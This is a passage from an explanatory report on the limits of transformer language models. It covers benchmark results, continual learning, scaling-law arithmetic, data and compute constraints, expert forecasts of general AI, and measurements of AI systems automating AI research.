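Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figure for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's result for Sol. OpenAI described its gain as a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two scores for Sol may cover different sets of games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise between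 two OpenAI models.

Astra's second score depends much more on memory than on longer reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". Chollet accepts such features if they are available to all users and weren't built for the test. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

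The results are compatible with a weaker version of Chollet's argument. Developers of recent models could see the format of ARC-AGI-3 and train on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that its own games have fixed rules and clear goals.

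Long professional tasks are still much harder. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark that gives agents up to eight hours for each task in fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Nobody has shown how many of the other failures come from novelty, accumulated errors or missing knowledge.

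### Learning after deployment

A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, but it loses what it learned once that text is no longer in its input, whereas a new employee improves over months. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers this inability to learn from experience a basic flaw of language models.

A long context postpones the problem. An agent writing 36 tokens a second would fill Kimi K3's million-token limit in under eight hours. The Qwen team's recall tests also showed that models don't use such long texts reliably.

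Written notes last longer. The software company Agno had GPT-5.6 agents write manuals while playing ARC-AGI-3's public games, then gave the manuals to the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that Flash scored 96.42 with the manuals, and Agno elsewhere gives a score of 37.33 without them. Agno sells agent software, and manuals for known games are much easier to use than lessons from one job that might apply to another. Still, the experiment shows that a model with fixed parameters can benefit a great deal from earlier experience. It is less clear that notes can hold skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which results look wrong.

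The remaining option is to keep changing the parameters. Transformers allow this, but training on new material tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material about new passages. Its accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without seeing the text, rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. But as it learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

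Updating fewer parameters makes a model forget less. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught new facts to a model with a large table of memory entries, changing only the entries most specific to those facts. Its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated the whole model. The argument for experts is similar, since a fact that occupies few parameters interferes less with others.

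Some companies already retrain their models continuously. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described releasing new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users had accepted. This is lasting learning from experience, but it pools feedback from many users on one narrow task. No one has publicly demonstrated a large general model that learns one job over several months and keeps its other abilities.

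### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰ | Proved, for limited precision |
| Some problems that computers solve in polynomial time are beyond it | Follows if TC⁰ is smaller than that class, which nobody has proved |
| Written steps don't remove this limit | Disproved in theory, given enough steps |
| Small errors make long answers impossible | Contradicted by systems that check or vote |
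| Language models can't solve new kinds of puzzle | Contradicted for ARC-AGI; untested for open-ended work |
| Looping can replace written reasoning in large models | Untested |
| A deployed transformer can't learn lastingly | Contradicted for narrow tasks; untested for a general model in a long job |

The last claim would be the easiest to test directly. A company could assign copies of one model to the same job for six months, with some keeping only written notes and others also updating their parameters each night. It could then test every copy on later tasks in that job, on a related job and on the abilities the model had at the start. If the copies that kept only notes did just as well, fixed parameters would matter much less than critics think.

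## Can compute and data keep growing, and what would more of them buy?

Ten times more training compute removes only about a third of the loss that training can still remove. Developers have made fast progress anyway by increasing compute four- or fivefold a year. They can probably keep up a similar pace for a few more years, but doing so would soon require enormous spending. Good human-written text is also already scarce enough to affect how they design models.

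### What ten times more compute buys

At the best split of compute between model size and data, shifting a little from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. For the size penalty A/N^α and the data penalty B/D^β in the Hoffmann formula, this requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore fall together as compute grows. The best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and putting that into the first penalty gives

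L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The reducible loss is L − E, the loss above the formula's floor. With the published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, it falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70. The table compares this with the corrected fit by Besiroglu's team.

| | Published exponents | Corrected exponents |
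|---|---|---|
| Power of compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Cut from 100 times the compute | 51% | 56% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

The total loss moves much less. By the corrected formula, going from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs lowers it from 2.14 to 1.96, or 8%.

### Is that a poor return?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord starts from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 for compute and defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew that steeply. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. He argues that better algorithms reduce the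 compute needed by a constant factor but don't change how fast it grows with accuracy.

The 20th-power figure depends on counting all of the loss as error. Ord says Hoffmann's results look even worse than Kaplan's because the curve bends on logarithmic axes, but a floor in the loss would produce exactly that bend. Subtracting the floor, E, straightens the curve, and compute then grows as roughly the sixth power. That is still steep, but the true power is uncertain because Videau's team showed that the fitted floor is unreliable.

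Ord is mostly right about algorithms. Gundlach's team found that moving from LSTMs to transformers did make the curve steeper, but sparsity has steepened it only slightly. If Tian's law holds, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by about 36% in a sparse model, compared with 34% in a dense one.

Small changes in loss can bring large changes in ability, as the comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher showed. Small gains in reliability also multiply over long tasks, but this explains less than it seems to. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would make the tasks a model can finish only 1.5 times as long. At that rate, going from GPT-4's 4-minute time horizon to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would take about 10¹³ times as much compute. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for most of the increase, so the rise in time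 horizons is poor evidence of what more pretraining compute would achieve.

Ho's capability scores give a more direct estimate. On average, ten times the training compute adds about 9 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 7 to 11 depending on the model family. At the recent pace, the frontier gains 9 points in about eight months. Each further 9 points takes another tenfold increase in compute, which supports Ord's description of the costs.

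Whether the return is poor depends on what the points are worth. Ord accepts that financial value may rise much faster than technical measures. If it rises more than proportionally with spending, it makes sense for a few companies to invest as much as they can. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example for test-time compute, where a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Ord's arithmetic therefore shows that progress through scale quickly gets expensive, but it doesn't show that the progress stops being worth the money.

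### How much text is left

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and projected that this would grow by half by 2030. Five hundred trillion words is roughly 650 trillion tokens, or about 20 times the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Much of the web is too low in quality to train on. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, adjusted for quality in a separate 2024 estimate and put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. Their figure already counts several passes over the same text.

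How long this lasts depends on how many tokens a developer uses per active parameter. V4-Pro used about 673, whereas Hoffmann's rule is 20. The table shows the training run that would use up the whole stock, based on the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token.

| Usable stock (tokens) | At 20 tokens per active parameter | At V4-Pro's 673 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
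| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| 1 quadrillion | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOPs |

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At V4-Pro's ratio, a run 1.6 times that size would use up the central estimate of available text. A developer short of text can still use more compute by making the model larger, but each token then costs more to generate. Scarce text would therefore raise the cost of running models well before it stopped them from improving.

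More text may also reduce average loss only slightly. The corrected Hoffmann formula predicts that going from 33 to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.013, though this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit it. Knowledge of rare facts and skills could still improve much more than that average suggests.

### Substitutes for new human text

Repeating training text works well at first, but each further pass adds less. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the value of each pass. By their fit, four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much, and the limit is about 16.4 times, however many passes are made. Their models were dense. Sparse models memorise more readily, so they may benefit less from repetition.

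Better training methods could extract more from the same text. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2025 that, with unlimited compute, using stronger penalties against memorising and combining several models would match a standard recipe trained on five times as much text. They used only 200 million tokens, so a large developer might not get the same gain.

Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, helps most when the model is rewriting human text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that, at larger data budgets, training on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on only rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Moonshot reported a similar benefit for Kimi K2. In its test, a model trained once on each of ten rewrites of a text scored 28.9% on SimpleQA,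 compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original.

Rewriting existing text makes its facts easier to learn but adds no new ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training repeatedly on unfiltered model output can make models lose rare information and then decline in quality. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

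Reinforcement-learning environments let a model produce new training material by attempting tasks, without the need for existing text. Each environment combines a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic scorer. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments with 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Each attempt teaches the model little, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Pretraining, by contrast, has a target at every token.

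Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks also brings diminishing returns. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta used over 400,000 GPU hours of this training in 2025 and found that results followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Further gains therefore require new and harder tasks, which are easiest to create for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. These substitutes for human text make it unlikely that a shortage of text will halt progress, but nobody has published a test of how far they can replace it in training the most capable models.

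### How fast compute is growing

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run on Epoch's 2026 list. Developers disclose so little that someone may have trained a model with more compute since.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lull in very large models to a shortage of processors and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* adds that companies kept building data centres in the meantime, so training runs could catch up quickly.

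Data centres, by contrast, have kept growing. Researchers measure their capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site at the time rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the biggest sites now draw about a gigawatt each.

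Spending has grown just as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The large cloud companies' spending on buildings and equipment was on course to exceed, by the third quarter, what their operations bring in.

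Chip supply is growing more slowly than the leading developers' demand. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI can't yet tell whether growth is slowing further. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

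These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, a leading maker, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all of its 2026 supply. Ordinary memory became scarce too. *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, a post on Alderson's personal blog, shows the price of one common type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects relief only when new factories open in 2028.

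### How the forecast for 2030 has fared

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast covers only what is physically possible, so it is still uncertain whether anyone will pay for such a run.

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOPs) | Evidence by late 2026 |
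|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Largest sites near 1 gigawatt and growing fast |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | No known run at this scale |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Rapid growth, but shortages |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Substitutes in use, limits unknown |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Far above current runs |

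The last row reflects the minimum time data needs to pass through the network and back. A larger run needs more of these passes in sequence, and past a certain point, adding processors doesn't make each pass faster.

So far, infrastructure has kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI calculated that the 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts, and at the current rate of doubling, a single site would reach that during 2028. Efficiency at the largest sites also seems to be improving faster than the forecast assumed. If computing power doubles every seven months and electrical power every ten, computing power per watt rises by over 40% a year, compared with 28% in the forecast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also finds that the large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4, as projected.

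Known training runs have fallen behind fourfold annual growth. At that rate, starting from GPT-4, the largest run would have used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in July 2025, which matches Grok 4 almost exactly. By late 2026 it would use about 3 × 10²⁷, six times the largest known run. Starting from Grok 4's size, developers would now need to multiply compute by about 4.3 every year to reach the target by the end of 2030. The forecast is therefore on course for capacity, but less clearly so for the size of training runs.

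Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that trains for more than a year misses the improvements other researchers make in the meantime. Growth could therefore slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

### What sparse models change

Sparse models ease the limits on arithmetic and energy. The energy saving is probably smaller than the sevenfold saving in FLOPs that Tian's team measured, because processors draw power even while they wait for data. If energy use is proportional to GPU hours, the saving is closer to 3.5-fold.

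Mixture-of-experts models make memory scarcer because they need more of it than equally good dense models. By estimates from Tian's law, a dense model as good as V4-Pro would have 400 to 850 billion parameters, so V4-Pro needs two to four times as much memory to hold its 1.6 trillion. Storing the parameters at low precision offsets some of this. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips multiply V4's 4-bit expert weights no faster than 8-bit ones, though future hardware could make 4-bit multiplication a third more efficient.

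Communication limits how sparse developers can make a model. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of four servers running for five days. Judged by FLOPs alone, the best model would leave 98.5% of its parameters unused for each token. But the servers couldn't complete the planned training for any design above about 96% sparsity. The best design they could run ended with a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design would reach in the same time.

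The same problem affects the 2030 forecast. If processors achieve 40% of peak speed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs over 300 days takes about 19 million H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision, close to all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At the 12.4% that Sarkar's team predicted for its recommended 256-processor design, it would take 62 million. A sparse model needs fewer FLOPs, so it may still be the better choice, but a forecast in FLOPs doesn't count the extra chips, memory and networking that the model needs.

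### Which limit comes first

Chip supply, including memory, currently looks like the tightest constraint, although Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that power would run short first and chips second. The price of renting processors rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for generated tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Chips used to serve users are unavailable for training.

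The evidence that chips limit compute growth more than power does is only somewhat stronger than the evidence against it. Outside observers see the same shortage of compute whether a grid connection or a chip delivery is late, and local power shortages can delay a site even when the country has enough electricity. Most of the figures also come from Epoch AI, so one mistaken assumption could affect several of them.

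Money may become the main limit towards the end of the decade. It isn't the immediate limit for the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examined Anthropic's plans. But after a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information reported that money is already the main limit. These companies rent out processors and are much smaller than Amazon or Google, so both accounts may be right about the companies they describe.

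OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown, which they can do only by taking a larger share of it. They had 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. It is therefore much more certain that growth in compute will slow around 2030 without such a speedup than that chip supply will limit it before power does.

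A loss of investor confidence or tight regulation could also end growth sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the trends to continue, but lists both among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress. Companies would keep buying chips, and each generation of chips would do more for the same price. By Ho's average, if training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the frontier would gain about 11 index points a year instead of 14. Progress would probably slow by more than that, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

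## What do researchers expect this path to lead to?

Researchers disagree about whether models like today's will reach general capability within a few years, will need further ideas first, or will never get there. Many of the arguments concern training, reliability or what counts as general, rather than the transformer itself. Predictions of an imminent plateau have the worst record so far, although predictions of imminent general capability have also tended to be too early.

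### General capability within a few years

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI systems do most AI development work while people set the direction. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, and it expects at least the second future.

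OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

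Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement that research needs, and that if progress stalls, resuming it might require a successor to the transformer. But it argues that progress rarely depends on such ideas, and counts the transformer and mixture-of-experts models among the few in recent history. It says researchers otherwise mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which AI agents are already good at.

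The best evidence for this position is the steady rise in capability and early signs that judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a project and asked its models for a better next step. A second model, given the project's outcome, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. In 127 moments when it was good, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Judgement is therefore still the weakest point in the argument, and the companies making the argument hold most of the data.

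### Slower growth, or missing ideas

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In 2025 he added an argument about reinforcement learning to his general case about the cost of scaling. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, raising the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more test-time compute, or roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs, but they can't repeat them once it costs as much as pretraining. However, the estimate comes from two charts for one early model, and training methods have improved since.

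Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. He pointed out that models do very well on tests yet generalise much worse than people, who learn a skill from far fewer examples. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had said a month earlier that general capability was about a decade away, because agents couldn't yet learn on the job or use a computer reliably.

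Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicted in October 2026 that general capability would arrive within two to three years, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. His timeline is now close to Anthropic's, but in April he listed learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning as problems still to solve, a list that resembles Sutskever's. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments take the technology seriously.

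This group's best evidence is that deployed models still don't learn a job the way an employee does. The main weakness in its argument is that nobody can say how large the missing ideas are. Continual learning might take a new architecture or a few years of engineering on the current one.

### A different kind of system

The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action, so a system can test plans before it acts.

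Yann LeCun argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is weakened by the redundancy of most visual data and by the fact that people blind from birth reason perfectly well.

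LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts neither words nor pixels. An encoder E turns the visible part of a video, x, into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the vectors of a hidden part, y. Training reduces the distance

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

where Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the model predicts a summary, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The slow copy is there because the model could otherwise get a perfect score by giving every input the same vector.

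Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published the strongest results in June 2025. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings to account for actions. To plan, the system predicts the vectors that would follow from many possible actions and picks the actions whose predicted vectors are closest to those of a goal picture. On robot arms in two laboratories that were new to it, it picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. In 2026 LeCun and others described a much smaller version, with 15 million parameters, that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

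These are real results in a field where language models are weak, but the tasks are short and simple. Leading video models, including V-JEPA 2, also scored close to chance on a Meta test of whether they notice physically impossible events, which people spot easily. V-JEPA 2's encoder is also a transformer. LeCun objects mainly to what language models predict and the data they learn from.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and stored facts. His best evidence is that models still produce confident false statements. The weakest point of his view is that it is hard to say what result would refute it, because leading models already run code and search databases, and he counts this as support.

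Richard Sutton objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. In 2024 he and colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. On a long series of image tasks, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Restarting a few little-used units from time to time prevented the decline, which suggests that the problem can be fixed. Sutton's objection also applies less to current models because of reinforcement learning. Nobody in this third group has yet built a system with anything like the breadth of a language model.

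### Surveys and forecasts

The survey most often quoted against scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which asked 475 people, two thirds of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. In the results, published in March 2025, 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. But a respondent who took "current approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs could say no and still expect reinforcement learning and long reasoning to succeed. Most of the results from those methods came later.

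In other surveys, respondents predict dates. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions continuously.

| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
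| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
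| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |

The institute's dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining that estimate with the dates gives only about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050.

Differing definitions explain much of the spread. Grace's team put the two questions to the same population of researchers, and the answers were 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. On Metaculus, requiring a robot to assemble a model car, among other things, adds four years to the forecast. Company leaders also define AGI differently. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His "Einstein Test", according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026),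 is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, a standard that a system could meet while failing Hassabis's.

Even so, differing definitions can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The institute's definition is demanding but leaves out physical work, so it is fairly close to what the companies describe. Yet its experts' median forecast is about two decades later than the companies'.

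### How past predictions turned out

Predictions of an imminent plateau have a poor record. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a year before GPT-4. LeCun said in the same year that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models soon answered such questions correctly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the faster trend in Epoch AI's capability index began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. They were partly right, since GPT-4.5 was a much larger model but gained little without long reasoning, but they wrongly assumed that no other source of progress would replace pretraining.

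Cautious forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

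Predictions that general AI capability was imminent have mostly been premature. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, and certainly within two. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic attributed over 80% of the code it merged to Claude, and its leaders put the share at 90% or more counting scripts and experiments. His prediction was roughly right for his own company, though late, and it wasn't true of programming in general. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When the group checked the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025, it found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

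OpenAI has a better record on one narrower prediction. In October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026, The Information reported. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached this goal, but it had defined the goal and measured the result itself.

Several predictions aren't due yet. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would outperform almost everyone at almost everything within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 no AI will accomplish eight of ten listed feats, which include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

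### How much research do AI systems do?

The first position depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the workday ratio counts the work handed to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

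Anthropic rates its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work it measured had reached AL5. The figure comes from internal records such as chat messages, and outsiders can't yet check it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its employees have.

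Having AI do more of the research does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. If AI made 90% of research a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would be only about nine times faster. Anthropic has found that human code review is already a bottleneck. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not dramatically accelerated progress. In a September card, it reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The difference may reflect a later change or a different measure.

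Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too limited to forecast where automated research is heading, so an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

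### When would the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or compute from outside. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve. Their condition multiplies three effects:

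return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the team sets the first factor at 1. It estimates the third factor at 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must be greater than 1/6.5, so each extra index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

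The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

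The threshold looks reasonable because it implies that better methods add about 7 index points a year, which matches what Ho's team found using a different approach. The 9% is much less certain. Self-reports tend to be too high, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean 4% per point. But the gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the first eight points had added 3% each and the last eight 15% each, the total would still be about fourfold, and the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't self-sustaining yet but appears to be strengthening.

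They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills where a program can check the results, such as software and mathematics. AI could then improve quickly on AI research benchmarks but much more slowly in messier work.

### Could AI find the next architecture?

If the transformer does have a limit, AI systems might find its successor themselves. Architecture research looks well suited to this, since an agent can change a design, train a small model and measure the loss. Agents are good at improving results on a fixed measure. In Anthropic's standard test, where a model has to speed up training code, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup.

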